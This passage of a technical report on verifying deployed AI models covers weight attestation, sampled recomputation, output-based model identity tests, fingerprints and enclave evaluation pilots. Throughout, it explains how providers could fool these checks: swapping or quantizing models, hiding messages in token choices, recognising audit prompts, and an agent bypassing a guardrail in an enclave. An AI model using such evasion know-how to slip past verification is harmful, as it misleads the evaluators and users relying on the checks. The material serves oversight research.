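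A provider could therefore replace just under half of the tokens in every reply without being caught. Song also describes a trick that erases the early part of a text from the later layers, which could avoid about 70% of the work of processing a long prompt and still pass most checks. He leaves it outside the guarantee because its only use would be to deceive the proof system, but a state under inspection might want to do that.

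The measured speeds don't yet show a saving either. Song's prototype took 450 seconds to prove a response from a model with 0.6 billion weights, using a weaker security setting that needs 153 samples. He has not finished the argument that this version hides the weights. FlashProve averages 9 seconds per request on a model more than 600 times as large, although on a faster GPU and with shorter texts. Song, an independent researcher, released the design as a preprint in November 2026, so other researchers have had little time to test it.

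Another approach takes less computation because it requires no proof unless somebody objects. Two parties run the same model on the same input and, if their answers differ, compare commitments to their intermediate results. They check the halfway point first, then halfway through whichever part contains the disagreement, and so on. In a calculation of 1,000 steps, they need about ten comparisons to find the first step on which they differ, and a referee has to recalculate only that step. Solberg notes that this requires exactly repeatable arithmetic and an honest party that has the weights. Only M's developer has the weights, so nobody could object unless a second copy ran somewhere both sides trusted.

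## Checking that the deployed model is the one that was tested

A safety score applies to the weights that the evaluator tested. Users get their answers from other machines, often months later, and the developer decides what those machines load. Two methods can check that the answers came from the tested weights. With *attested serving*, an enclave hashes the weights it loads and proves the hash to each user before it answers. With *recomputation*, the developer keeps a log of its answers, and a verifier later has some of them rerun on the registered weights.

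### Attested serving

Suppose an enclave has tested M and published the score with M's root. The developer then serves M from other enclaves, all running software the verifier has approved. When one of them starts, its software copies the weights into protected memory, then hashes that copy and signs the root, as the test enclave did. A user's program checks the chip's report, compares the root with the published one, and sends the prompt only if the two roots match. The hashing happens once per start, so it doesn't slow down individual answers.

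The software has to hash the same copy that it will run. If it hashed the file on disk and then read the file again, the host could swap the file between the two reads. The software must also block later changes to the weights, because the start-up measurement wouldn't reveal them. If the developer splits M across several hosts, each host can hash its own chunks, and the approved software can combine the results into the full root.

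This check protects only the users who make it. A developer could keep a few attested copies of M for people who ask for a report and serve a cheaper model to everyone else. An app that refuses to send prompts without a valid report would protect all of its users. But the developer usually writes the app, so outsiders would need to inspect the app too.

Large companies already serve AI models from enclaves. Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) handles AI requests that Apple devices send to servers. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) announced in June 2026 that Apple and Google had built a platform for PCC on Google Cloud. The platform uses Intel TDX and the confidential mode of NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs. Google's Titan chips help protect the start-up process, and the host software is open source so that outsiders can inspect it.

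The announcement doesn't mention a hash of the model's weights. PCC is meant to keep users' data private, so users mainly need to know that the software won't leak their prompts, whichever weights it runs. PCC is therefore good evidence that companies will serve models on this kind of hardware, but not that anyone attests which model is answering. A developer could probably add a weight hash by changing only the software.

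*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty mechanisms for governing AI models in use and finds that fifteen rely on technology already in commercial production. But that readiness depends on the deployer cooperating. The threats Ansari lists from a dishonest deployer include subverting attestation and lying about which model is deployed.

Even when an honest developer deploys the right weights, a bug in the serving software can make the model give wrong answers. *DiFR* recounts how one such bug at Anthropic went unnoticed for weeks in 2025. It stopped the model from choosing the most likely tokens, so some English prompts got replies containing Thai or Chinese characters. A hash of the weights would still have matched, but recomputing the answers on a correct system could have exposed the bug.

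### Recomputing a sample of the answers

For recomputation, M's developer records each request and answer, along with the settings that produced the answer. At the end of each day, it combines the records into a Merkle tree and sends the verifier the root. The verifier picks records at random only after receiving the root, so the developer can't alter the chosen ones. The developer then opens those records, and a trusted machine reruns the requests on the registered weights.

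That machine needs all of M's weights. *DiFR* acknowledges that, for this reason, its methods can't help an outsider check a closed model. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, likewise has the verifier rerun the work on its own hardware. For M, the rerun would have to happen in a facility that both sides trust, such as an enclave. The facility would have access to users' prompts as well as the weights, so it should release only a verdict on each record.

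If 0.1% of the answers came from another model, a random sample of 3,000 records would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them, by the same formula as for weight chunks. A test that made no mistakes would then detect it. This chance doesn't depend on the size of the service, but much rarer cheating would probably go unnoticed.

The developer could also log M's answers while sending users something else. To prevent this, the service could give each user a signed receipt containing a hash of the answer, and the user could later ask for proof that the same hash is in the committed log. For a million answers a day, the proof would take 640 bytes, the same size as the proof for one of M's chunks. Without receipts, the only deterrent is the expense of running M as well, which is the deterrent Song relies on.

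### Why honest reruns differ

Rerunning a request often gives a different answer even when nobody has cheated, because of the same rounding that complicates zero-knowledge proofs. *DiFR* cites an experiment in which researchers sent the same prompt 1,000 times to the model Qwen3-235B, with deliberate randomness switched off, and got 80 different answers.

To see why the order of additions matters, suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, the result of 1,004 rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 leaves it at 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A GPU adds millions of numbers in parallel, and several things change the order:

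- **Batching.** A server processes several requests together, and the number of requests affects how the software divides up the work.
- **Hardware.** Each generation of GPU has circuits that add numbers in groups of a fixed size. An NVIDIA A100, for example, adds eight products to a running total in one step.
- **Software.** A new version of a maths library may divide the same calculation differently. Cankaya found that one such update changed a model's internal values by 1 to 5%.

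The verifier can feed the logged answer back into M and check, at each position, which token M would choose given the logged text before it. One changed token then counts as one mismatch instead of altering the rest of the answer. This is also faster than having M generate the answer again.

Services also add deliberate randomness so that answers vary, generating it from a starting number called a *seed*. If the log includes the seed and the verifier knows the sampling method, the verifier can reproduce the random choices. Without the seed, it can only judge whether each token was plausible.

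### Tests that tolerate small differences

One way to handle rounding is to compare M's internal activations and allow small differences. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) has the provider save the 128 largest activations from the last layer once every 32 tokens. It uses the largest because rounding disturbs them least. In 2,000 runs of Llama 3.1 8B, the power of two in the stored number matched exactly for 99.5% of the top 128 values but only about 91.5% of all 4,096. A compact code reduces each record to 258 bytes, or about 8 bytes per token.

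The verifier recalculates the activations and accepts the record if the differences stay within three fixed limits. Ong and colleagues report no false alarms and no misses in experiments where they changed the model, the prompt or the numerical precision. Runs without these changes also stayed within the limits when the two sides used different GPUs or software for the same step.

*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a practical use of the method, in which developers trained a language model with text generated on computers whose owners they had no reason to trust. Validators could check the work up to 100 times faster than the computers produced it. Owners earned rewards for valid work and paid penalties for invalid work, and didn't know which batches the validators would check.

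*DiFR*, however, reports that fixed limits fail to detect minor changes such as quantization. The saved activations do contain the necessary evidence, since a detector trained separately for each model could use them to recognise a 4-bit copy from a few tokens. A more basic problem is that the record shows only that M processed the text, not that M wrote it. A provider can write any text it likes, run M over it once and save valid activations.

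The main method in *DiFR* uses the seed to check how the provider chose each token. M gives every possible next token i a score, ℓ_i. The software generates a random number g_i for each one from the seed, multiplies it by the *temperature* T, a setting that controls how varied the answers are, and picks the token with the highest total:

z_i = ℓ_i + T × g_i

The verifier calculates the same totals and subtracts the logged token's total from the highest one to get the gap. Suppose T is 1 and the provider's machine gives "cat" 5.0 + 0.1 = 5.1 and "dog" 4.6 + 0.6 = 5.2, so it logs "dog". On the verifier's machine, rounding lowers the score for "dog" to 4.48, so its total is 5.08, which is 0.02 below the total for "cat". Rounding can explain a gap this small. If the provider had used another model and logged "horse", with a total of 3.1 on the verifier's machine, the gap would be 2.0. In the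 experiments, more than 98% of tokens from honest providers had no gap at all.

The table gives results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models tested. Each figure is the probability that a group of tokens from an altered setup looks more suspicious than a group from an honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| What the provider changed | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
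|---|---|---|---|
| Used the wrong seed | 0.9999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Stored the weights in 4 bits | 0.978 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Stored its working memory of the text in 8 bits | 0.832 | 0.979 | 1.000 |
| Raised the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 | 0.528 | 0.624 | 0.769 |

The small temperature change was hard to detect because the researchers had counted outputs from several kinds of hardware as honest, which widened the range of normal differences. When the verifier used the same GPUs and software as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect it.

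Without the seed, a verifier can measure how likely the logged tokens were on average, but a provider can cheat that test. *DiFR* ran a 4-bit copy and adjusted its temperature until the average matched the original's. The average-likelihood test then did almost no better than chance at detecting the copy, while the seed-based test still worked. A second method in *DiFR* compares compressed activations and needs no seed. It recognised a 4-bit copy from two tokens and used 25 to 75% less data than the method of Ong and colleagues, but it also can't show which model wrote the text.

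The 95% figure assumes a perfect test, and none of these results comes close to one. *DiFR* evaluates its detectors at false-alarm rates of up to 1%. At a 1% rate, a verifier that judged 3,000 answers one at a time would expect about 30 false alarms, and that number would vary by about five from one sample to the next. If 0.1% of the answers came from another model, there would be only about three frauds, too few to notice against that variation. Averaging over many answers doesn't help, because it dilutes the few bad ones. To expect less than one false alarm in the whole sample, the verifier would need a rate below 1 in 3,000. A completely different model should be easier to detect than a 4-bit copy, but the published figures don't establish a rate that low for single answers.

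### Reproducing every bit

Cankaya argues that the differences between honest reruns are mostly predictable, so the verifier needn't tolerate them. He also warns that a dishonest provider could exploit any tolerance to hide a message in its choice among acceptable tokens, or to run unreported work on the same machines with modified software.

He ran unmodified serving software on several kinds of NVIDIA GPU. Repeated runs matched in every bit if he kept the GPU type, the software and the number of requests in the batch the same. Two A100s rented from different companies gave identical results, and the H100's results matched those of the newer H200. The runs that didn't match used a GPU operation that adds numbers in whatever order they arrive. He found this operation only in software for some models with integer weights, so a developer could avoid it by choosing different software for M.

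To allow an exact rerun, the provider has to record the following, in addition to the request and the sampling settings:

1. the type of GPU
2. the exact weights, in the format the service uses
3. how the work was divided among GPUs
4. the software versions and any custom code
5. the number of requests in the batch at each step

The first four rarely change, so most of the extra logging is for the fifth, which takes only one number per step on simple systems. In Cankaya's tests, the number of other requests mattered but their content never did. But *DiFR* points out that in a mixture of experts, other requests can affect which parts of the model a token passes through, so if M is one, its developer may need to log whole batches. The provider can also save a hash of one set of activations from the end of the calculation. Because those activations depend on everything before them, a matching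 hash is strong evidence that the whole calculation was the same.

The verifier doesn't need the same GPUs. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates their rounding on an ordinary processor, and tested it on Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights. For a 4,000-token text, the program reproduced all 71 million values recorded in one part of the model. It also reproduced complete passes through the model for shorter texts. This could make a shared facility easier to trust, since the two sides could build it from simpler processors that both know how to inspect.

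The program doesn't yet cover mixtures of experts, although Cankaya expects that adding them would require no new kinds of arithmetic. On the H100, NVIDIA's library sometimes uses undocumented code for short texts. In one step of a 100-token run, 37.9% of the values were wrong. Until somebody closes these gaps, the facility for M would need GPUs of the right type.

Replaying the work on a different type of GPU without such a program can still reveal large changes, but not small ones. In tests that replayed A100 work on an H100, changing the quantization format made a difference about 27 times as large as the normal difference between the two GPUs. Changing the number of requests in the batch made a difference no larger than normal, so a provider could have hidden extra requests.

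Some newer software gives the same result for any batch size. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, uses such software for its V4 models and reports very little slowdown, while an earlier version from another company ran about 20% slower. Such software makes exact reruns easier, but it also removes the evidence of how many requests ran together. Cankaya suggests that an agreement could instead require software whose rounding depends on whatever the verifier wants to monitor.

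Checking even a large service this way takes little computing power. Cankaya estimates that rerunning 3,200 answers of 6,000 tokens each, including prompts, would take three server processors a day for a model that uses 100 billion weights per token. Imitating the GPU's rounding could raise that to about thirty processors. He estimates a 96% chance of catching a provider that falsifies 0.1% of its records.

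That figure is too optimistic if the provider falsifies whole batches, because the 3,200 answers come from only 50 batches of 64. If 0.1% of all batches were false, checking 50 of them would have only about a 5% chance of finding one. The verifier should therefore pick answers separately, even though it may then have to recreate a full batch for each one.

### When the verifier can compare only the text

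Some services combine several models and outside tools, and a verifier may be able to compare only the final text. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification of Nondeterministic Compound AI* (Alimoğlu, 2026) reports a September 2026 test of this kind of comparison. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 answered questions several times, and a small language model measured how far apart the answers were in meaning. With a distance threshold of 0.608, the test accepted 44 of 45 pairs of honest answers to the same question and rejected 104 of 105 pairs of answers to different questions.

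It did much worse when the provider replaced answers with confident false ones to the same questions, and the threshold accepted 27 of 29. One false answer reversed the order and dates of two American Civil War battles, but was only 0.115 away from a correct rerun because both texts were about the same battles. Rerunning the question more often didn't help, since it only gave a more precise measurement of the same small distance.

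Alimoğlu then set a separate threshold for each answer. He reran the question five times, measured the distances between the reruns, and used their average plus one standard deviation as the threshold. If the logged answer was typically further from the reruns than that, he rejected it. This caught 19 of the 29 lies and accepted all 15 honest answers. The best fixed threshold that also accepted every honest answer, chosen with hindsight, caught nine lies. With only three reruns, the per-answer threshold rejected three of the 15 honest answers.

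These are small samples from one artificial system, and the false answers came from prompts that asked for them. A substitute model that usually answers correctly would probably be even harder to detect, so similar meaning is poor evidence that M wrote a text. The result fits the finding in *DiFR* that allowing at once for many kinds of hardware an honest provider might use hides small changes. Both tests work better when the verifier measures normal variation for the particular case.

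### System prompts, filters, tools and routing

An exact match shows that M's weights produce the logged text from the logged input. That input usually includes more than the user typed, because the service may add a system prompt, earlier messages, search results, and markers that separate the speakers. The log must therefore contain the complete input as M received it, and the parties should register the parts that the developer controls. If the system prompt is secret, the developer can commit to it and show it only to the trusted facility.

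Innocent differences in this added text can make the same model look like a different one. *DiFR* tested five companies that offered Llama 3.1 8B to the public. Groq's answers were close to those of the original model, and SiliconFlow's matched the 8-bit version it advertised. Answers from Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more, probably largely because both used an older conversation format and system prompt. Alimoğlu had a similar problem when his software picked up settings from the computer it ran on. Two untampered answers to the same question were 0.95 apart, which exceeded his threshold for tampering, until he fixed the system prompt.

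Tools and filters need their own records. A web search may return something different tomorrow, so the log should include the result that M received, and the rerun should use it. The rerun can show how M responded to the result, but not that the search returned it. A filter may block or rewrite M's answer, so the log needs both M's original answer and what the user saw.

Routing is harder to check by sampling. Suppose the developer sends the 0.1% of prompts that mention dangerous viruses to a different model. This could be a reasonable precaution or a way to hide what M does with them. A random sample of 3,000 answers would contain only about three such cases. Each record should name the root of the model that answered, and the verifier should take a separate sample from each route. With attested serving, the routing software can run inside an enclave, so the enclave's measurement reveals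 any change to the routing rules.

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) applies attestation to a safety filter, or *guardrail*, on an AI agent (a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks). The developer, who wants to keep the agent's design secret, places it inside an enclave along with a public program that passes every message through the guardrail. For each answer, the enclave provides a signed report containing the public program's measurement and a hash of the question and answer. A user can then confirm that the answer went through the stated guardrail.

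Their prototype ran the open-source agent OpenClaw in AWS Nitro enclaves. The user's check detected every simulated attack, including changes to the guardrail's code and to the answer. Writing answers and running the guardrail took 25 to 38% longer in the enclave, and each signed report added about a tenth of a second. The enclave also needed a larger server, which cost 19 cents an hour instead of 1 cent. Unlike the attestable audits of Schnabl and colleagues, which certify one tested model, this method lets a developer update its agent without repeating an audit.

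Jin and colleagues warn against reading or advertising a proof of guardrail as a proof of safety. Meta's Llama Guard 3, one of the guardrails they used, caught only 54% of the unsafe content in their test, so a harmful answer could easily come with a valid proof. Because the guardrail is public, a dishonest developer can also practise getting past it. If the agent can run commands inside the enclave, it may be able to bypass the guardrail. Jin and colleagues suggest limiting the secret part of the agent to text instructions, and asking users to accept proofs only for guardrails that other researchers have tested thoroughly.

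The prototype also doesn't prove which models ran. The agent used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 through an ordinary API, and even Llama Guard ran on an outside service. The signed report covers the code that called those services and handled their replies, but the user still has to trust that each service ran the model it claimed to.

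## Recognising a model from its answers

Recomputation requires the developer's logs, and attested serving requires the developer to run M in enclaves. When neither is available, a verifier can still send prompts through the API and study the replies. This can show whether a service behaves like M, but not whether it has loaded M's weights.

### Measuring the distance between two sets of answers

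Language models choose their words partly at random, so the verifier has to compare many answers. It sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of M, called the *reference*. It then checks whether answers from the two sources resemble each other as much as answers from the same source do. The *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) expresses the difference as one number:

MMD = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2 × E[k(p, q)]

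Here p and p′ are two answers from the reference, q and q′ are two answers from the service, k measures how similar two answers are, and E is the average over all such pairs. If both sources run the same model in the same way, the MMD should be close to zero.

Suppose the verifier asks each source to pick heads or tails ten times, and k is 1 when two answers match and 0 otherwise. The reference picks heads eight times and the service picks it twice. Within each source, 29 of the 45 pairs of answers match, a fraction of 0.644. Between the sources, 32 of the 100 pairs match, a fraction of 0.32. The MMD is therefore 0.644 + 0.644 − 2 × 0.32, or about 0.65.

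The verifier uses a *permutation test* to check whether 0.65 is unusually large. It pools the 20 answers, splits them at random into two groups of ten, and recalculates the MMD. Only 2.3% of the possible splits give an MMD of 0.65 or more. A verifier that flags a service when this share is 5% or less would flag this one.

The rule keeps false alarms at or below 5% if an honest service uses the same settings as the reference. The miss rate depends on the substitute. If M picks heads 80% of the time and the substitute picks it 20% of the time, an honest service fails this test less than 1% of the time, but the substitute passes about 36% of the time. With 20 answers from each source, the substitute's pass rate falls to about 4%.

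### Early audits of commercial services

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) applies this method to language models. Its k counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for quantized models and for models that added a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern) to their text.

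"Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?" reports tests of 31 services that nine companies offered in the summer of 2024 for four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than $1. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. That doesn't prove that Perplexity had swapped the model, since quantization or a badly implemented setting can also change the answers. The paper discloses that Percy Liang, who co-wrote it, co-founded Together AI, one of the companies whose services passed every test.

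Cai and colleagues found that such tests miss many quantized copies. When they ran the MMD test on smaller models, it detected quantization less than 20% of the time, and usually close to the 5% expected by chance. They also trained text classifiers to distinguish four models from their 8-bit versions. These were right 49 to 52% of the time, whereas classifiers in earlier research told different models apart about 98% of the time. Exam scores didn't help either. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a general-knowledge test, and its 8-bit version scored 77.8%.

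A provider that mixes in a few answers from a substitute is also hard to catch, as shown by the experiments in which the substitute gave one-fifth of the answers. The MMD test therefore works best against a provider that replaces the whole model with a clearly different one.

### Allowing for differences between honest services

Honest services also differ from one another, because they choose their own temperature, add system prompts, or penalise repeated words. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, argue that such settings shift all of a service's answers in a similar way, whereas a part-time substitute produces a few answers that the claimed model would find very unlikely. Their method feeds each answer through a local copy of the claimed model and calculates a score:

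z = Σ(s_t − H_t) / √(Σσ_t²)

Here s_t measures how unlikely token t was under the model, and H_t and σ_t² are the mean and variance of s_t under the model's predicted distribution at that position. The auditor adjusts the temperature in the calculation until the scores for the whole batch centre on zero, then counts the answers that still score above 3.

In theory, a batch of 200 honest answers should contain fewer than one such outlier. To allow for unusual settings, the auditor generates answers from the local copy under 16 to 19 configurations and bases the threshold on the one that produces the most outliers. This produced thresholds of five to eight outliers per 200 answers.

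Mei and colleagues at TokenRhythm Technologies tested 26 services they considered honest, and the highest false-alarm rate for any of them was 6.9%. They judged honesty from each provider's documentation and a short test of its settings, so they could not be certain which model each service ran.

They also compared their method with two older ones, the MMD test and the rank test from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*. The rank test scores one answer from the service and checks where that score falls among the scores of many answers from a local copy. In their main comparison, neither older test detected a substitute model that supplied a tenth of the answers, although they had adapted both tests themselves. The table shows how much detection depends on what the provider changes.

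| What the provider changed | Source | How often the test detected it |
|---|---|---|
| All answers came from another model, outside the Llama family | Gao and colleagues | 100% |
| All answers came from another Llama model | Gao and colleagues | 75 to 76% in two examples |
| The model had a small amount of fine-tuning | Gao and colleagues | Over 50% |
| 10% of answers came from another developer's model | Mei and colleagues | 99 to 100% |
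| 10% of answers came from the previous version of the model | Mei and colleagues | 0 to 69% |

The last row matters most for M, because its developer would probably have older versions to substitute. In the worst case, with longer answers at default settings, the test caught the previous version at most 7% of the time, even when that version supplied a quarter of the answers. Services using 4-bit weights also almost always passed when the answers were short.

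In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) check a model without needing a local copy of it. Much as in the heads-or-tails example, they ask five simple multiple-choice questions 50 times each. For each question, they use a standard statistical test to compare the counts with those from 1,000 reference answers. They then combine the results using a formula that gives extra weight to the clearest differences. They tested 16 models, substituting each in turn for each of the other 15. For the four models they studied most closely, more than 99.5% of decisions were correct. An audit of one of these four cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents.

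Those results apply when a substitute answers every request. A genuine model could also fail the test if its settings were changed. Like *KBF*, the method suits a customer checking a reseller, but not a verifier that distrusts the official API.

Some unofficial resellers seem to supply a different model from the one they advertise. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 such services in the code of 187 research papers and tested 24 models sold by three of them. The researchers used LLMmap, a tool that sends a fixed set of prompts and finds the closest match in a database of known models. Eleven of the 24 matched the wrong model. For example, two resellers' versions of GPT-5 looked more like GLM-4-9B, a small open model, than GPT-5.

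A correct match can also be misleading. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched its own LLMmap fingerprint at all three resellers, but its score on a medical exam fell from 83.8% on the official API to about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues could not determine why. An evaluator that relied on LLMmap alone would have accepted a service that behaved very differently from the official API.

Zhang and colleagues measured the error rates on three honest and three dishonest services that they set up themselves. LLMmap wrongly flagged honest services 3% of the time and missed dishonest ones 5% of the time. The MMD test had rates of 4.7% and 18.7%. Even with LLMmap's lower rates, an auditor that checked 1,000 services, 50 of them dishonest, would flag about 48 dishonest services and 29 honest ones, so a flag justifies further investigation but doesn't prove cheating.

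### Where the reference answers come from

All of these tests need a trusted reference, but M has no public copy to serve as one. If the developer supplies the reference answers, it can produce them with the same wrong model it uses for the service, and the two sets of answers will match.

An enclave could provide the reference without revealing M. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes one that links a signed hash of the weights to the inputs, system prompt and output. The verifier could then confirm that the reference answers came from the registered weights. With the multiple-choice method, the enclave would need to release only the counts for five questions. The method in *API-TAIL* needs M's token probabilities, so the verifier would send the service's answers to the enclave and get back the number of outliers.

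The parties could instead record reference answers during an earlier supervised session, such as the original safety test. The developer could then serve M on ordinary hardware, and the verifier could check it as an ordinary customer. But the session would have to use the public version's settings. When Mei and colleagues audited a service that openly added its own system prompt, their test flagged it 79% of the time with short answers and 99% with longer ones. The parties would also have to record new reference answers after each update to M.

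As with safety tests, a provider that knows how an audit works can prepare for it, and Miao and colleagues warn that a reseller may recognise the prompts. The verifier should therefore keep its prompts secret until it uses them, make them resemble normal requests, and replace them regularly. Asking five questions 50 times each costs little but is easy for a provider to notice. The rank test and the method in *API-TAIL* can use varied, natural prompts, so they are better suited to auditing a provider that may try to deceive the verifier.

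### Fingerprints planted by the owner

A model's owner can also add a fingerprint deliberately. *Validation of GPU Computation in Decentralized, Trustless Networks* (2025) describes how the owner modifies the original model and releases only the fingerprinted version. For example, the owner can fine-tune the model to give a particular, unlikely answer to a secret prompt. If a suspicious service gives the same answer, the owner has evidence that somebody copied the model.

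A fingerprint planted in M helps a developer find stolen copies, but it is much less useful to a verifier that distrusts the developer. The developer could train the fingerprint's secret answer into a cheaper model, which would then pass as M. A fingerprint that the verifier chose would have the same weakness once the developer learned it. Planting a fingerprint also changes the weights, so the developer would have to do it before registering M's root and running the safety tests.

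A *natural fingerprint* is a pattern that the model already has. *VerIDeep* (2018) proposed one for customers who upload their own neural network to a cloud company. Before uploading the network, customers use it to find inputs whose outputs are sensitive to changes in the weights. They can later send those inputs to the cloud and compare the outputs. The method works because the customer, who is the verifier, starts with the genuine model.

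*What Your Model Threw Away and Why You'll Want It Back* (2026) proposes a check that doesn't reveal the weights. The developer must transform a given input into a different one for which the model produces exactly the same output, which should be difficult without access to the model. Success would show only that the developer has the model, not that it is the one answering users. The proposal is so far theoretical.

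### Showing that one model derives from another

Sometimes the verifier needs to know whether a model came from M, not whether it is identical to M. A developer might say that its public model is a fine-tuned version of M, or present a modified copy of M as a new model to escape a restriction. *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection* (2026) defines the task as separating modified copies of a model from models that others trained independently. A good fingerprint has to survive any modification that preserves the model's performance, whereas an identity test should fail when the developer changes the weights.

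Comparing the weights directly may not work. According to the survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), fine-tuning, deleting some weights, or merging a model with another can defeat fingerprints based on weights. The survey describes an alternative, *REEF* (2024), which gives two models the same inputs and compares their internal activations. It uses a measure called *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), which in its simplest form is:

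CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

Each row of X contains one model's activations for one input, and Y contains the other model's activations for the same inputs. Each column of X and Y has its average subtracted. ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result is 1 if the two models arrange the inputs in the same pattern and close to 0 if the patterns are unrelated. Reordering the activations within a layer doesn't change the result.

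In one experiment, *REEF* compared Llama 2 7B with five models derived from it and five unrelated ones. The method separated the two groups, and most of the similarity scores settled after 200 to 300 inputs. But five unrelated models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. Even with no false alarms among them, the true rate could be as high as 45% at the 95% confidence level.

A verifier can't run this test through an API, because the test needs both models' activations. An enclave could run it and release only the similarity score, signed together with the two models' roots. Two 1 TB models wouldn't fit on the eight-GPU host at once, but the enclave could run them one after the other. It would need to keep only about 5 MB from the first model if it saved 8,192 activations for each of 300 inputs.

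The parties would have to agree before the test on the cut-off for counting a model as derived from M. A 4-bit copy of M is clearly derived from it, even though the activation test in *DiFR* could tell such a copy from the original after two tokens. A merged model is a harder case, because M may have supplied half of its weights or only a small fraction. Before relying on a cut-off, the parties should measure the error rates on fine-tuned, merged and quantized models of about M's size. Even if a model is shown to derive from M, M's safety score wouldn't automatically apply to it.

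## What the pilots did and found

Researchers have tried most of these methods on open models, often with one team acting as both developer and evaluator. Pilots between separate organisations are rarer. OpenMined, the non-profit that develops PySyft, supplied the software for a rehearsal in 2024 and for the Google pilot in 2026. Participants in the Google pilot believe it was the first to protect one organisation's secret weights and another's secret questions in the same enclave.

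### The 2024 rehearsal

OpenMined ran the first pilot with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body now called the AI Security Institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues write in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that, to their knowledge, this was the first AI evaluation across two organisations to use NVIDIA's H100 enclaves.

Neither side put a real secret at risk, because GPT-2 stood in for one of Anthropic's private models and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, stood in for the institute's confidential questions. Each organisation set up a PySyft server with its asset and a mock version of it. The enclave ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud and combined an H100 with AMD's SEV-SNP. Before the servers could communicate, the parties had to agree to change their firewall rules to let in each other's traffic.

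The test followed nearly the same steps as the double-blind protocol described earlier. The researcher who wrote the test code also attached policies on what could enter or leave the enclave and how the code could run. A shared log recorded each action, and only that researcher received the result.

With everyone on one call, the procedure took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the assets into the enclave, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. People spent the rest, about 96% of the time, preparing and approving the test.

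The 28 minutes don't include the preparation within each organisation. Trask and colleagues had planned to assess the pilot partly by how long each party took to get permission to take part, but they don't report those times. Getting permission could be the longest step for a company lending out a real model.

The outside researcher could see GPT-2's whole architecture because PySyft could not yet hide it. Both sides also relied on NVIDIA and Microsoft services to check the enclave's signed reports. Someone else could in principle run such a service, but the parties would then have to trust that operator.

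Since both assets were public, a leak would have harmed nobody. The pilot therefore tested whether two organisations could complete the procedure, not whether Anthropic would trust the enclave with its own weights. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* likewise describes the 2024 test as providing useful feedback on missing features but falling short of the main goal of having two organisations protect assets they wanted to keep secret.

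### The 2026 test of a secret model

Google DeepMind and its partners announced the second pilot on 27 August 2026. One evaluator was the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). Fortune (2026) reported in January that Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, had launched the non-profit to promote outside audits of leading AI models. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities that creates AI benchmarks, supplied the questions.

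Google supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card* (2025) is dated 22 July 2025, so the model was about 13 months old when the partners announced the test. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), Google had introduced it as the fastest and cheapest model in the Gemini 2.5 family. The partners call it "frontier-class", which somewhat overstates its abilities, but for this test it mattered more that its weights are secret.

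The model ran on a single Google Cloud machine with Intel TDX and one H100. The H100 has 80 GB of memory, so the model's weights were probably less than a tenth the size of M's. The machine used Confidential Space, Google's service for running approved programs in enclaves. Inside it, Google's serving software ran Gemini and exchanged data with other programs over a channel that exists only within the machine. PySyft handled code submission and approval.

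AVERI used prompts that no model had ever processed, from the reserve set of AILuminate, the MLCommons safety benchmark. They covered chemical, biological and other weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Trask and colleagues write that the suppliers who produced the prompts worked under strict non-disclosure rules. AVERI staff had served on the MLCommons working groups that defined the hazards and what counted as a violation, but MLCommons did not share the prompts widely with those groups.

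AVERI encrypted the prompts before the test, then decrypted Gemini's answers and had its own staff grade them. In the full double-blind protocol, the enclave can grade the answers and release only a score. Receiving the answers let AVERI's staff judge difficult cases and look for patterns in the failures. The chip's signed report can at most show which software produced the answers, so anyone relying on the grades would also have to trust AVERI's graders.

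This grading also makes the results harder to compare with others. MLCommons normally grades AILuminate answers with a group of AI models tuned for the purpose, and human graders may be stricter or more lenient. Trask and colleagues also refer to version 1.0 of the benchmark when they introduce the prompts and to version 1.4 when they describe the criteria, but they don't explain how the two versions relate.

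Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested the same model with its own private prompts, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore's context. OpenMined reports that Google could not see the prompts or the answers in either test. The partners have published almost nothing else about the Singapore test and have not said who graded it. The test shows that a second evaluator, a government institute, could use the system with its own questions.

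### How the pilot departed from its design

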